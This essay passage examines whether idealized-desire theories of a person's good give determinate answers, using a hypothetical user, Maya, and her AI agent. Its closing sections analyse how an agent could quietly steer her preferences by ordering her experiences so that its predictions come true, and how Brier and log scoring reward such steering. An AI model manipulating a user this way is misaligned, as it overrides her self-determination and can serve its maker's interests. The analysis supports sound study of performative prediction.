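Perhaps she should use all of them. But *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter of *Rationality and the Structure of the Self*, quotes Brandt's admission that there is a problem about "simultaneous adequate representation" of the alternatives. He advised bringing the outcomes to mind as vividly and as equally as possible, and accepted that our finite minds will fall short of ideal rationality. A theorist could give the ideal advisor a mind without this limit, but would still have to explain what makes representations equal. A number and a remembered voice have no common scale of vividness, and fifty pictures of the laboratory might outweigh one picture of home.

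A defender of determinacy might appeal to description invariance, the principle in rational choice theory that a person's preferences should not depend on how her options are described. Fisher argues that people with imperfect knowledge often don't violate this principle when a new description changes their choice, because they may not realize that the two descriptions are equivalent. An ideal advisor, however, knows that twenty-five days a year together and 340 days apart are the same arrangement, so she must value them equally.

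This rules out an advisor who likes the move under one description and dislikes it under another. But the principle requires only a single verdict, and either verdict would satisfy it. An informed Maya who has dwelt on the cheerful pictures and an informed Maya who has dwelt on the gloomy ones can both be consistent.

Velleman's objection therefore shows that a list of facts does not fully specify an informed self. It makes little difference in the case of the man with the bottle of petrol, since no accurate picture of drinking petrol will make it appealing to him. The objection matters most when a person already has strong feelings on both sides and the emphasis placed on the facts could decide between them.

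### The order of reflection

Even after fixing how Maya represents each fact, someone must still decide which fact she considers first. Her final desires may depend on this order (path dependence), because a fact's effect on a desire may vary with what she has already considered. If each fact raised or lowered a desire by a fixed amount, the total would be the same in any order.

Suppose that Maya's desire for a research career and her desire to live near her family both start at 6 on some scale, and that only the first changes. Visiting the laboratory adds 4 to her desire for research. A long talk with a retired scientist about everything he missed halves that desire, whatever its level at the time. If she visits first, her desire for research goes from 6 to 10 and then to 5, so she prefers to live near her family. If she has the talk first, it goes from 6 to 3 and then to 7, so she prefers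 research. She has the same two experiences in both cases.

*On the limits of idealized values* by Carlsmith gives the example of a man who meets Suzy. She loves the Stoics, is interested in cryptocurrency and is about to start a medical residency. He moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and starts spending time with libertarians. If he had met somebody else that year, he might have ended up with quite different values. Carlsmith suggests that idealized reflection might be contingent in the same way, even if the person eventually reads every book and has every experience.

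Stories like this are only weak evidence about idealized reflection. Most people never read the books they would have read with someone else, and they might change their minds again if they did. With the numbers above, Maya can't make the order stop mattering by repeating her experiences. After enough repetitions, her desire for research swings between about 8 after each visit and about 4 after each talk, so her preference depends on which she did last. With other numbers, or if the visits and talks lose their effect with repetition, she might settle on one answer. Repetition therefore doesn't guarantee that different orders lead to the same preference, but the example can't show how often it would fail for real people.

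Another way to avoid the problem is to skip the process and describe a self who already knows everything. Carlsmith doubts that this would pick out a single self, because several equally well-informed versions of him might value very different things. Muehlhauser and Williamson also seem to expect some divergence, since the simulated selves who vote in their proposal start from different times in a person's life and develop along different paths.

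If the order of reflection does affect where it ends, it is hard to see why any one order would be correct. So the philosophical part of the argument is fairly secure, and the main uncertainty is the psychological question of whether order has this effect. Railton's hope that small changes would lead predictably to one informed self depends on people's desires being mostly insensitive to order, at least in the long run.

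### Greenie and her ideal selves

Horne (2022) argues in *Too Many Cooks* that idealization itself multiplies a person's options. This challenges the view that theories based on desire give more definite answers than theories of objective value. Horne quotes Joshua Gert's explanation of that view's appeal, which is that desires can more plausibly all be compared on a single scale of strength than objective values can.

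Horne accepts that idealization removes some options. A child who wanted to be a dinosaur or an eighteenth-century pirate has no reason to try once she knows the facts. But idealization also gives people reasons to do things they have never considered. Someone might discover that the local Morris dancers, who perform English folk dances, offer the companionship he was missing. A person could make a great many such discoveries, but a single life has room for only a few.

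Horne's main example is Greenie, who wants health, happiness, intellectual stimulation and good relationships, as most people do, and also has a very strong desire to protect the environment. She could become a conservationist in Rangat, a marine biologist in Port-aux-Français, a climate scientist in New York or an investment banker in Brussels who backs green technology. Perhaps these lives would be equally good for her. An objectivist can at least exclude a life of violent eco-terrorism, because there are objective reasons not to kill people. Horne thinks a subjectivist may have to include it. Greenie isn't currently considering blowing up power stations, but if she lived that life, she might find the planning absorbing, love her comrades and have an overwhelming sense of purpose.

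Horne then presents a dilemma. If one ideal self can compare all of these lives and finds them equally attractive, Greenie has equally strong reasons to choose each of them. If no single self could take them all in at once, as Rosati also argued, Greenie has several ideal selves. The marine biologist and the conservationist would probably get along, but the terrorist would despise the conservationist's comfortable life, and the conservationist would find the terrorist's violence horrifying.

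Horne counts both outcomes as forms of indeterminacy. The first is only a tie, which a slightly better salary in Brussels would break, but the second is a conflict between the terrorist and the conservationist that a better salary would not resolve.

The number of ideal selves Greenie has depends on whether an idealization must keep as many of her existing desires as possible. Horne doubts that it must. Greenie values her health, but it might be rational for her to become an investor and ruin her health if this brought her rich experiences and did enough for the environment. Horne goes further and says that a person has as many ideal selves as there are consistent sets of desires and values to start from, including sets with only one member.

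This way of counting seems too generous. Someone with ten compatible desires has 1,023 possible starting sets, but only one of them contains all ten. Full information and good reasoning can justify dropping a desire that depends on a mistake or conflicts with something else, but they don't obviously justify dropping a desire with neither problem. A theory that requires keeping such desires can exclude most of the 1,023 sets, and it might exclude the terrorist too if Greenie hates violence.

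But this stricter theory doesn't help when desires conflict. Maya can't keep both her wish to do research in the distant city and her wish to see her parents every week. There are at least two ways to give up as little as possible, and a rule against needless losses doesn't determine which to use. Horne makes a similar point about a Greenie who also wants to help the working poor in her home town and care for her elderly parents.

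### Elegance and closeness as tie-breakers

A subjectivist could try to choose between a person's ideal selves by using the virtues people look for in theories, such as simplicity and elegance. But if these virtues are objective values that count regardless of what Greenie cares about, it seems inconsistent for a subjectivist to appeal to them. The subjectivist could answer that the virtues are part of what makes a point of view ideal. Horne argues that every ideal self must then already have them, so they can't give any ideal self priority over the others. The virtues might show that some candidates weren't really ideal, but it would take another argument to show that only one would remain.

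Horne's argument doesn't rule out that such an argument could succeed. But elegance seems a strange guide to how to live, since the most elegant Greenie might be the one who cares about nothing except the environment.

A more natural tie-breaker is closeness to the actual person, which Horne thinks is tempting but mistaken. Greenie could follow the ideal self who keeps the most of what she already values. Philosophers of science sometimes make a similar claim about theories, that if two fit the evidence equally well, we should prefer the one that requires less change to our existing beliefs.

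It can be unclear which ideal self is closest to a person, partly because there are several ways to measure closeness. We could count the desires that an ideal self keeps, or weigh them by their strength, by how long the person has had them, or by how many of her other attitudes depend on them. These measures can give different results. Maya has been interested in her scientific problems since she was a student, but if her attachment to her sister is stronger, weighing desires by duration might favour research, while weighing them by strength might favour her family. Some people will also have several ideal selves who are equally close on any measure.

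Horne also asks why closeness should matter. One answer is that the closest ideal self will be richer and more complex than a single-minded one. But an ideal self who starts from only a few desires may be just as complex, because she will acquire others that follow from them. Richness would also be another value that needs a defence. Another answer is that people care about their present selves in a special way. Horne replies that we idealize because our present desires are often mistaken, and that a person's starting point is just a set of psychological facts with no authority of its own. In Horne's view, no ideal self is more truly the person than another, since each is simply a better version of her.

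This last part of the argument is less convincing than the point about measurement. People find subjectivism attractive largely because it ties a person's good to her and not to some admirable stranger. If her starting point has no authority, it isn't clear why a theory should idealize her rather than anyone else. A subjectivist can reasonably give some weight to how close an ideal self is to the person's starting point. This might rule out Greenie's more extreme ideal selves, but closeness is hard to measure, so it won't reliably select a single ideal self.

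### Choosing a procedure

Perhaps a theory should choose one idealization procedure and accept whatever idealized self it produces. Carlsmith asks what would make a procedure the right one.

Some agents would be easy to idealize without changing their values. Carlsmith imagines a robot called Clippy, whose program stores its goal of maximizing paperclips in a slot. Engineers could make Clippy smarter and better informed without touching the slot, then check that the goal hadn't changed. People have no such slot. Their beliefs, habits and values are tangled together, and according to the view Carlsmith is examining, a person's values are whatever the right idealization procedure produces. A person therefore can't test a procedure by checking whether it preserved her values. She needs another way to distinguish idealization from brainwashing, and Carlsmith considers three.

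A theorist could choose the idealization procedure without reference to the person's attitudes. Full information is the most promising candidate, because someone who has it has nothing left to learn. But Carlsmith doubts that anything recognizably human could have it. He imagines Galaxy Joe, a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. Galaxy Joe can't explain the appeal, but he compares it to abstract jazz and warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculous mistake. Carlsmith isn't sure whether to trust him, and points out that we wouldn't consult a galaxy-brained version of a dog before deciding whether to put the dog down. In a passage that Murphy quotes, Sobel raised the related worry that people owe their "capacity to value in the ways that we do" partly to the limitations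 that idealization removes.

Full information would also leave a lot undecided. If the facts a person knows now don't determine what she should want for its own sake, it is hard to see why knowing all the facts would. She would still have to decide how much weight to give simple general principles when they clash with her intuitions about particular cases. Carlsmith questions whether she could borrow standards from physics or mathematics, such as a preference for simple theories. We can sometimes check the results in those fields, but he asks why standards that lead to the truth there should apply to values, where, on this view, there is no independent truth to find.

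Alternatively, we could use whatever procedure the person herself endorses. This fits the spirit of subjectivism better, but she may be torn between procedures just as she is torn between lives. A group that disagrees about how to vote can't resolve the disagreement by agreeing to vote in the best way. Her answer might also depend on the weather or what she had for breakfast. It also isn't clear why her views about procedures should take priority over her other attitudes. In one of Carlsmith's examples, Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes she didn't. Idealization usually removes the sadistic desire, but Harriet's wish to be rid of it is also just a desire.

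Using the procedure a person now endorses also means that she can't be wrong about which procedure to use. But people do question their own ways of reflecting. Someone who learns that her favoured method would make her give up a value she cherishes may reasonably decide that the method is flawed.

Asking which idealization procedure a person would endorse after idealization is circular, because we need a procedure to find out. One could try to escape the circularity by stipulating a very demanding procedure, such as having ten copies of her think for a thousand years and check every step. Carlsmith finds that he always wants to ask why it shouldn't be a hundred copies and a billion years, and who will check the copies' work.

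This argument is more general than those about pictures and order, since it doesn't depend on how people's desires respond to information. But its conclusion is more limited, because it shows only that each way of choosing a procedure has a serious drawback, not that the procedures would give different results.

### Why self-ratification is too cheap

One could break the circle by accepting any procedure that the person would endorse after undergoing it. Carlsmith responds that "Self-ratification is too cheap", and one of his examples shows why.

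An altruist learns that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to her. The novel contains no falsehoods or direct logical errors. Should her idealization include reading it? If she reads it, she will become an egoist, think she ought to pursue her own interests, and be glad the book opened her eyes. If she doesn't, she will remain an altruist and be glad she avoided a book that would have made her selfish. Both procedures are self-ratifying, because she would endorse whichever one she followed. Self-ratification therefore can't tell her whether the novel is a form of brainwashing or a source of insight.

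Many other procedures will also lead a person to approve of them. If a procedure gives her new values, and she sees that it has led her to pursue them, those values give her a reason to approve of it. Carlsmith thinks that someone could probably brainwash him into maximizing paperclips and leave him convinced that his new values were right.

Still, the test would exclude a procedure that reliably left people wishing they had never gone through it, and that would be a good reason to reject the procedure. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes a person with similar regret, who would prefer to be single if she married and married if she stayed single. It is reasonable to require self-ratification, but not to treat it as sufficient.

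A commenter on Carlsmith's post suggested that a better test is to idealize in small steps and have the person at each stage approve the next. Because approval comes before each change, the altruist would decide about the novel while she is still an altruist, and she would probably decline. The commenter admitted that even these decisions involve value judgements, and that different ways of idealizing a person could balance her conflicting desires differently. Maya might approve one month at the laboratory and then another, or one month with her parents and then another. Each step could seem sensible to her at the time, and the two sequences could still lead to different lives.

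### What convergence would settle

These arguments would matter little if every reasonable procedure gave the same result, which Carlsmith thinks might happen. The order in which a person learns things might make no difference in the end, and extra time and checking might eventually stop changing the answer.

An idealization procedure converges in one sense if its result stops changing when someone runs it for longer. Several procedures could each converge in this sense and still end in different places, just as a ball released in a landscape with two valleys will come to rest in one or the other depending on where it starts. A defender of determinacy therefore needs the procedures to agree with one another, not just to converge individually.

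The best reason to hope that a person's informed selves would agree is that they share a body, a temperament and a past, and full information removes any differences that come from ignorance. Railton's reason for optimism is close to this. But it doesn't explain why the selves would agree about how to weigh two things they all value. On the view that a person can't work out from facts alone what to want for its own sake, there is no particular reason to expect such agreement.

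Idealized selves could also agree for a bad reason. Carlsmith imagines an idea so infectious that it would take over every version of him on the way to full information, whatever he did to avoid it. All his informed selves would then agree, but it would be natural to think something had gone wrong with them. Someone who defines his good by what those selves want has no obvious grounds for saying so.

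### What survives

A safer reply is that idealizations can disagree about a lot and still rule out many outcomes. Carlsmith doubts that many of his possible idealized selves would want to maximize helium or eat as many bricks as possible, so it would be a mistake for him to devote his life to either. Similarly, people who can't agree on a voting procedure may still all reject one that makes everybody lose.

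One life is determinately better for a person than another if every admissible idealization ranks it higher. Suppose Maya's fourth option is a dull job in a town where she knows nobody. Her three advisors disagree about research, family and faith, but they all rank the dull job last. Under this rule, each of the other three lives is determinately better for her than the dull job, which settles three of the six possible comparisons between the four lives. An agent that arranged the dull job for her would be wrong, even if it later persuaded her to like it.

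The rule requires all admissible idealizations to agree, so a single eccentric informed self can prevent an answer. Horne's generous way of counting would admit many eccentric selves, while a theory that forbids needless losses would admit fewer, so the rule could settle more questions. The standards for admissibility therefore matter even if they never reduce the candidates to one.

Some people may have only a few admissible idealizations, but how much the idealizations disagree matters more than how many there are. If a hundred informed versions of Maya disagreed only about which suburb she should live in, an agent would have little room to do harm. It would have a great deal of room with only two versions, if they disagreed about whether she should live near her parents or join a religious community.

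Carlsmith also suggests that we could tolerate some indeterminacy, as we tolerate the vagueness of words like "bald". This seems right for choices on which most of a person's idealizations agree. It is less comforting for Maya, whose idealizations are divided over her choice. Horne thinks it sensible to flip a coin between two equally appealing boxes of cereal, but not between two lives, and quotes Ruth Chang's view that a life built from arbitrary choices "makes a travesty of the human condition". Others, including Gert, think a theory is better for leaving people free to choose between several reasonable lives.

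Even after these replies, a person's admissible idealizations can agree about poison and petrol, and agree that some lives would be bad for her, but disagree about which good life she should lead. This is most likely when her strongest desires conflict, or when each option would change what she cares about. The arguments don't show how many people are in this position. Nobody has taken an actual person through a full idealization, let alone by several routes, and Maya has three informed selves only because the example stipulates it.

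## Views on how to settle the choice among idealizations

Suppose Maya's admissible idealizations include one informed self who favors research, another who favors family and a third who favors faith. Her agent still has to decide whom to write to on Monday. It could hold a vote among these selves, let the actual Maya choose which to follow, or act only where they agree. It could also conclude that none is a better choice than the others and pick one arbitrarily.

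### A parliament of Mayas

Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest a parliament, a model they adapt from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An AI would simulate many versions of Maya, give some of them seats, and let them vote and make trades, which leaves room for compromise. A self who cares most about Maya's parents and a self who cares most about science might agree on a part-time job at a laboratory an hour from home, even if neither would have put it first.

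Muehlhauser and Williamson say they would consider themselves better informed about what they value if they knew how their own parliaments had voted. For example, someone who learned that nearly all her informed selves would leave her job would have reason to reconsider it, whether or not the vote defines her good. In a comment on their article, Yudkowsky said the parliamentary model appeals because it sounds like a workable way to turn one person's conflicting wishes into a single output.

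Horne considers a more ambitious version, the democratic solution, in which the selves' vote determines what the person should do. Horne expects the extreme selves to cancel each other out, so Greenie's parliament would reject eco-terrorism and settle on something like conservation or climate science.

But somebody has to choose a voting rule. If Maya's three informed selves each cast one vote for their favourite life, the result is a three-way tie. Suppose instead that the agent simulates nine Mayas, who come to hold the three outlooks in unequal numbers and rank the lives like this:

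| Outlook | Seats | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific | 4 | Research | Family | Faith |
| Religious | 3 | Faith | Family | Research |
| Family-minded | 2 | Family | Faith | Research |

Plurality rule selects research, which has the most first choices, although five of the nine Mayas rank it last. The Borda count gives a life two points for each first choice and one for each second choice, so family life wins with 11 points, against 8 for each of the others. Another common rule eliminates the life with the fewest first choices, which is family life, and transfers its votes. Its two supporters' votes go to faith, which then beats research by 5 to 4. The agent can therefore make any of the three lives win by choosing the rule, without changing any Maya's ranking.

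A defender could insist on electing the life that would beat each of the others in a two-way vote, which here is family life. It beats research by 5 to 4 and faith by 6 to 3. But there may be no such life. If the religious Mayas preferred research to family life, research would beat family life by 7 to 2, family life would beat faith by 6 to 3, and faith would beat research by 5 to 4. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785.

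The result also depends on which options are listed. Suppose the agent must use the Borda count, but adds a second research post that all nine Mayas rank just below the first. With four options, a first choice earns three points, a second choice two and a third choice one, and the original research post now beats family life by 17 to 16. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the problem extends beyond the Borda count. Any rule that always produces a consistent ranking of three or more options, respects unanimous preferences and ranks each pair without regard to the other options must make one voter a dictator.

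Muehlhauser and Williamson recognized that the choice of members could also decide the result. If most of the lives open to a person would drive her insane, choosing members at random might lead to "a vote by the mad". Excluding the insane is easy to justify, but it is harder to decide how many simulations should begin from Maya's student years, when science absorbed her, and how many from a year when she was homesick. Adding three simulations that favor family life would be enough to give it a plurality.

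Trading raises another problem, because what a member can demand depends on what happens if the talks fail. In Bostrom's original version, one member chosen at random would then decide alone. According to Arbital, Thomas Cederborg noticed that this gives a hostile member a lot of power. Suppose that one member in a hundred would use sole control to do a hundred times as much harm as any other member could do good. If the talks fail, the others have a 99 per cent chance of gaining 1 and a 1 per cent chance of losing 100, which is on average slightly worse than nothing, so they would do better to give the hostile member almost everything it asks for. An informed self who despised Maya, as Griffin imagined his might despise him, could therefore ruin the bargain with very few seats.

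Horne is fairly confident that social choice theory, the study of voting rules, can supply a procedure that always gives an answer. Maya's parliament suggests that having several such procedures is the harder problem. Carlsmith doubts that anyone could identify the best voting norms for such a parliament without relying on the values of the person it advises.

Horne rejects the democratic solution for another reason. Even if Maya learned the result, it might not motivate her. Some of the nine may have backed family life because they love her parents, and others only because they disliked the alternative more. She has little reason to be moved by a decision that rests on such mixed reasons and on calculations she could never do herself. Horne thinks the democratic solution therefore gives up much of what made it attractive to base a person's good on her desires. An agent could do the calculations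 for her and explain them, but she could still reasonably ask why the total should matter.

An agent told to follow the vote should therefore arrange part-time work near Maya's family if someone has already fixed the Borda count, the nine seats and the three options. If nobody has, the instruction leaves the agent free to steer the result by choosing them itself. Yudkowsky acknowledged that in his plan for humanity, too, the choice of how to pass decisions to everyone would still affect what they decided.

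### Choosing an ideal self to trust

Horne's own proposal, the trusteeship solution, leaves the final choice among idealizations to the actual person. Under this proposal, Maya should do what a particular ideal self would want her to do, namely the one she would choose to become if she could survey all her ideal selves at once. Horne compares that ideal self to a trustee, who looks after someone's interests by using his own judgement rather than just taking instructions.

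The proposal keeps Maya's good connected to what she cares about now, and it resembles how people already pick role models, or turn down promotions because they don't want to become the kind of person who would succeed in the job. But if Maya is idealized because she is ignorant and muddled, it seems odd to then let her actual self decide. Horne replies that idealization has already removed the petrol and the pirate ship. Every ideal self who remains is well informed and consistent, so Maya can't choose an irrational one.

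Maya might choose the research self and then, a year later, start living as the family-minded self would advise. Horne says this need not be a mistake, but the old advice is no longer enough to justify it. By then Maya has moved, made friends in the city and perhaps come to value sticking to her decision. She may go home only if an idealization that starts from these new circumstances and values would still favour going.

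Carlsmith considers the rule that a person should do whatever she would do with full information. Suppose Maya has full information and asks what to do. Under the rule, she should do whatever she would do in exactly her present situation, which is what she is trying to decide. At some point she has to decide without consulting a further version of herself. Carlsmith concludes that people must partly create themselves, and that an ideal self has only as much authority as the actual person gives it. One of his friends was distressed that his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self, even if every idealization led to it.

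This makes the choice sound arbitrary, and Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out account of why it isn't. The philosopher Ruth Chang has tried to give one in *Hard Choices* (2017). In her example, you taste some lemon sorbet and some apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. If they were equally good, adding whipped cream to the pie would make it better than the sorbet. But you may find that the cream improves the pie and the pie is still no better than the sorbet. So neither dessert is better, and they aren't equally good either. Chang calls such options "on a par", and thinks that careers in philosophy and law can be on a par too.

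In Chang's view, when options are on a par, a person can commit herself to one of them and so give herself a new reason to choose it. Philosophy Break's *Ruth Chang on Making Difficult Life Decisions* quotes the closing lines of a paper by Chang, which say that this is how we make ourselves who we are. In *Commitment, Reasons, and the Will*, Chang (2013) uses romantic love as the model. Committing oneself to a partner itself creates the special reasons that a couple have, whereas a promise gives someone a reason because there was already a norm that people should keep promises. In *Voluntarist reasons and the sources of normativity*, Chang argues that this could also explain why some rational people have most reason to work on Wall Street and others to teach or go scuba diving.

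Chang, in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, grants that powers to create reasons just by willing them "seem mysterious". If Maya can create a reason for research this way, she could presumably undo it after a bad week at the laboratory, which makes it hard to see how she was committed. Schaab (2019), in *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint*, argues that Chang's account can't by itself explain how a commitment can be an act of will and still bind the person who makes it. Schaab suggests that someone who commits herself holds herself accountable, and so comes under an obligation to herself.

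Chang's theory fits the actual Maya better than it fits her informed selves, each of whom firmly prefers one life. The actual Maya may find that none of the three lives is better than the others, and that a small rise in salary wouldn't make one better. If Chang is right, Maya's agent can't make the commitment for her. It can rent her a flat near the laboratory, but this doesn't give her the kind of reason that her own commitment would. The agent should bring her to the point of decision and let her decide.

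### The agent's menu

In Horne's imagined survey, Maya sees all of her ideal selves. A real agent would have to show her only a few, and choose their order and how much detail to give. It might introduce the religious Maya through a recording of evening prayer or a weekly timetable of chores. It might show her the scientist just after a discovery or in the third year of a failing project. Each of these would be an accurate picture of an admissible self.

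Horne's solution requires a definite fact about which self Maya would choose, and Horne accepts that the original problem would return without one. But the order and vividness of a presentation, which can change what she wants from a job, can presumably also change which self she wants to be. Horne imagines Greenie looking at the eco-terrorist and realizing "with a rush" that this is what she has been looking for all along. Horne means the example to show that people won't always choose the most familiar self. A good presenter could also produce such a rush, perhaps for a different self on another occasion.

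If the agent predicted which self Maya would choose instead of showing her the options, it would still influence her choice, because it would have to decide what the imagined survey is like, including whom she meets first. That influence would be harder for her to see.

Letting Maya choose still has an advantage over holding a vote on her behalf. She can ask for a fourth option, ask what a bad day at the laboratory is like, or ask for someone else's account of the religious community. How well this protects her depends on whether she notices what the agent has left out. Under the trusteeship solution, the agent must present the selves as fairly as it can and do what she decides, but the solution includes no standard for a fair presentation.

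### Acting only on agreement

Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal suggests a more cautious policy, in which the AI considers how far it can trust an extrapolation before acting on it. He named three things that should make it hesitate. "Spread" is unpredictability in what the person would want, as when she has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is conflict in what she would want, as when she won't want the banana if she gets it but will complain if she doesn't. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to her as she is now. She might agree with it at once, agree only after years of education, or find it incomprehensible.

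Spread covers ignorance as well as indeterminacy, since whether a person wants the banana may depend on facts that are fixed but unknown. The AI responds to ignorance and indeterminacy the same way. If spread and muddle are too great, it leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, or shuts down safely, rather than guessing. Where humanity's future depends on decisions people haven't yet made, it leaves their options open.

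Yudkowsky also thought that an AI should need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. His example was an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. He thought this might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. He had doubts about building such rules in from the start, because requiring wide agreement could also block improvements to the programmers' first attempt.

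He was writing about humanity, but a similar policy could apply to one person. The agent would act only where all of Maya's admissible idealizations agree, so it would never have to favour one over another. It could still help her a good deal, because all her informed selves would want it to keep her out of the dull job in the strange town, look after her health and save some money. Arbital compares this to an AI that makes sure nobody's pizza is poisoned but doesn't interfere with the toppings.

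The main objection is that the agent would often have nothing to say. Nobody has measured how often, but arithmetic shows how demanding unanimity is. Suppose the agent puts a yes-or-no question to several idealizations, each with an independent 90 per cent chance of answering yes. Three of them will all give the same answer about 73 per cent of the time, ten about 35 per cent of the time, and a hundred almost never. Even if each had a 99 per cent chance of answering yes, a hundred would be unanimous only about 37 per cent of the time.

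Idealizations of the same person are not independent, so they should agree more often than this, but they are least likely to agree on the questions where Maya most wants help. More thorough idealization could make them agree even less. In *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, a discussion of Yudkowsky's proposal, one participant argues that "The more we extrapolate, the harder coherence becomes", and would rather make people's present wishes coherent before extrapolating them. For Maya, this would mean settling the conflict between science and family before idealizing her, but she wanted the idealization to help her settle it.

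A designer might relax the rule and require only 90 out of 100 idealizations to agree. The agent could then answer more questions, but its answers could again depend on which idealizations are counted. A designer might also be tempted to revise the definition of an idealization until the selves agree. Arbital considers some revision reasonable if a definition yields no agreement even about obvious matters, but warns against making a dozen attempts. The definition that finally produced agreement would probably be the first one whose remaining flaws nobody could see.

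An agent can also steer Maya by doing nothing. If the laboratory's offer expires in June while the religious community will take her in any year, an agent that waits for agreement makes research less likely. It can reduce this effect by telling her about the deadline and asking the laboratory for more time. The rule probably permits this, since none of her informed selves would want her to miss the offer by accident. But the agent can't keep every option open for ten years, and her parents are getting older. The policy works best as a limit on what the agent does without asking, and someone still has to make the remaining choice.

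### Picking a cereal and picking a life

The choice among idealizations may not need to be settled. Muehlhauser and Williamson allow an AI's procedure to be imperfect, but say that a theory defining a person's good must give an unambiguous answer in every case. One reader objected that such a theory should be no more precise than its subject, and that only a procedure for acting has to produce a definite result. By analogy, a theory of heaps of sand would be suspicious if it sorted every pile precisely into heaps and non-heaps, because the concept of a heap is vague.

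This is a good defence of the full-information account as a theory. A proponent can say that Maya's good leaves three lives open and that there is no further fact. But Maya's agent is following a procedure, so it still needs a way to decide what to do next.

In *Picking and Choosing* (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguish choosing an option because one prefers it from picking one without preferring it to the others, as a shopper does with identical cans of soup. A shopper who insisted on a reason to prefer one can would never take any. If Maya's three lives are like the cans, her agent can pick one at random. This spares Maya years of pointless worry and keeps the agent from favouring the life that it would find easiest to arrange.

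A life matters more than soup, but high stakes don't make it irrational to pick. If someone has to open one of two doors, with a fortune behind one and nothing behind the other, and has no clue which is which, she should just open one, because thinking for longer won't help her.

A better reply is that the shopper is indifferent and Maya isn't, so a small bonus would settle only the shopper's choice. But a small improvement to Chang's sorbet or pie wouldn't settle the choice between them either, and most people would order one without much thought. So this difference doesn't explain why it seems wrong to choose a life by tossing a coin.

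Unlike the sorbet eater, who can have pie tomorrow, Maya gets these ten years only once, and they will change the person who looks back on them. In a later essay, *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit argued that standard decision theory mainly suits medium-sized decisions, not very small or very big ones. She used "opting" for big decisions that transform the person who makes them, and distinguished it from conversion and drifting. Maya could easily drift into research if her agent arranged a visit, then a short project, then a flat, without ever asking her to make the larger decision.

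Many people also think hard about large decisions even when they believe that either option would be acceptable. Ullmann-Margalit (2007), in *Difficult Choices*, observes that rational choice theory cannot account for this, because if the aim is to maximize some value, a choice can be hard to calculate but not difficult in principle. Either the agonizing is a mistake, or it does something that the theory leaves out. Carlsmith and Chang would say that it is part of how a person decides who to be. If so, a coin flip could settle which life Maya gets, but she would not have decided who to be, which only she can do.

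Chang argues that hard choices can't involve indeterminacy. If it were indeterminate what someone should do, it would always be rational to settle the matter arbitrarily, and then nothing about the choice itself would be hard. A defender of picking can agree that indeterminacy makes arbitrary choice rational, but conclude that such choices are less hard than they feel. Neither side can settle the dispute by appealing to how hard the choice feels, because they disagree about whether that feeling is a good guide.

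The two sides can also agree that Maya wouldn't mind if her sister picked the cereal, but would probably mind if her sister tossed a coin to decide whether Maya joined a religious community, even after hearing that neither outcome was better. Whether an agent wrongs her by choosing for her is a separate question. But if the coin toss is acceptable because neither outcome is better for her, then the theory gives no reason, for her sake, to object when the agent instead picks the life that suits its maker.

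## How an agent can select an idealization and make it true

An agent can settle Maya's future without tossing a coin or announcing a choice. It can predict that she would want a research career, keep helping her as she asked, and prove right a few years later.

### From a prediction to her endorsement

The process has five steps:

1. More than one outcome is admissible for Maya, so no fact about her makes research, family or faith the right prediction.
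2. The agent predicts one of them, say research.
3. It keeps helping her. It suggests things to read, writes to people for her and books visits, and it has to do all this in some order.
4. Because her desires depend partly on that order, she comes to want research.
5. She looks back and endorses the result, as she would have endorsed either of the others.

An agent can make its chosen idealization true without lying or doing the person an unusual favour. In the earlier example, Maya preferred research only if her talk with the retired scientist came before her visit to the laboratory. An agent that has predicted she would prefer research can make the prediction true by booking the talk for March and the visit for May. Maya would have agreed to both appointments in either order.

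If the facts about Maya favoured another life, the agent would be wrong about her. But because her idealized preferences are indeterminate, no fact about them made the agent's prediction false at the time, and by the end her own considered opinion matches it.

The mechanism fails if Maya's considered preferences are hard to move. How hard they are to move is an empirical question, and the numbers below are based on the assumption that the agent can move them a long way.

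### What steering does to the agent's score

Suppose that Maya, left alone, has a 40 per cent chance of ending up in research, a 35 per cent chance of living near her family and a 25 per cent chance of joining the religious community. By choosing the order of her experiences, the agent can raise any one of these to 90 per cent, which leaves 5 per cent for each of the others. These numbers are invented.

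The Brier score is a common measure of a forecaster's accuracy. It is the sum of the squared gaps between the probability the agent gave each life and the outcome, which counts as 1 for the life Maya leads and 0 for the others. A lower score is better. An agent that leaves Maya alone and forecasts 40, 35 and 25 per cent will score 0.545 if she chooses research, 0.645 if she chooses her family and 0.845 if she chooses the community. The average, weighted by the chance of each choice, is 0.655. When a forecast matches the real chances, the average score equals 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities.

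| What the agent does | Research | Family | Community | Best guess is right | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 40% | 35% | 25% | 40% | 0.655 |
| Steers towards research | 90% | 5% | 5% | 90% | 0.185 |
| Steers towards family | 5% | 90% | 5% | 90% | 0.185 |
| Steers towards the community | 5% | 5% | 90% | 90% | 0.185 |

All four forecasts are perfectly calibrated: across many people in Maya's position, each life comes about as often as the agent said it would. Checking calibration alone would therefore reveal no fault in any of them, and anyone who chose between agents by Brier score would choose one that steers. The logarithmic score ranks them in the same order, with the average loss falling from about 1.08 to 0.39. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, note that this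 score is the negative of the loss that developers use to train large language models.

The three steered forecasts score the same. Without steering, Maya was more likely to end up in research than in the community, but this makes no difference once the agent can bring about either with 90 per cent reliability. Any further incentive, however slight, then decides which life she gets, because following it doesn't make the agent's forecast less accurate. For example, the agent's maker might earn a small fee from the laboratory, or the laboratory might reply to emails faster than the community does.

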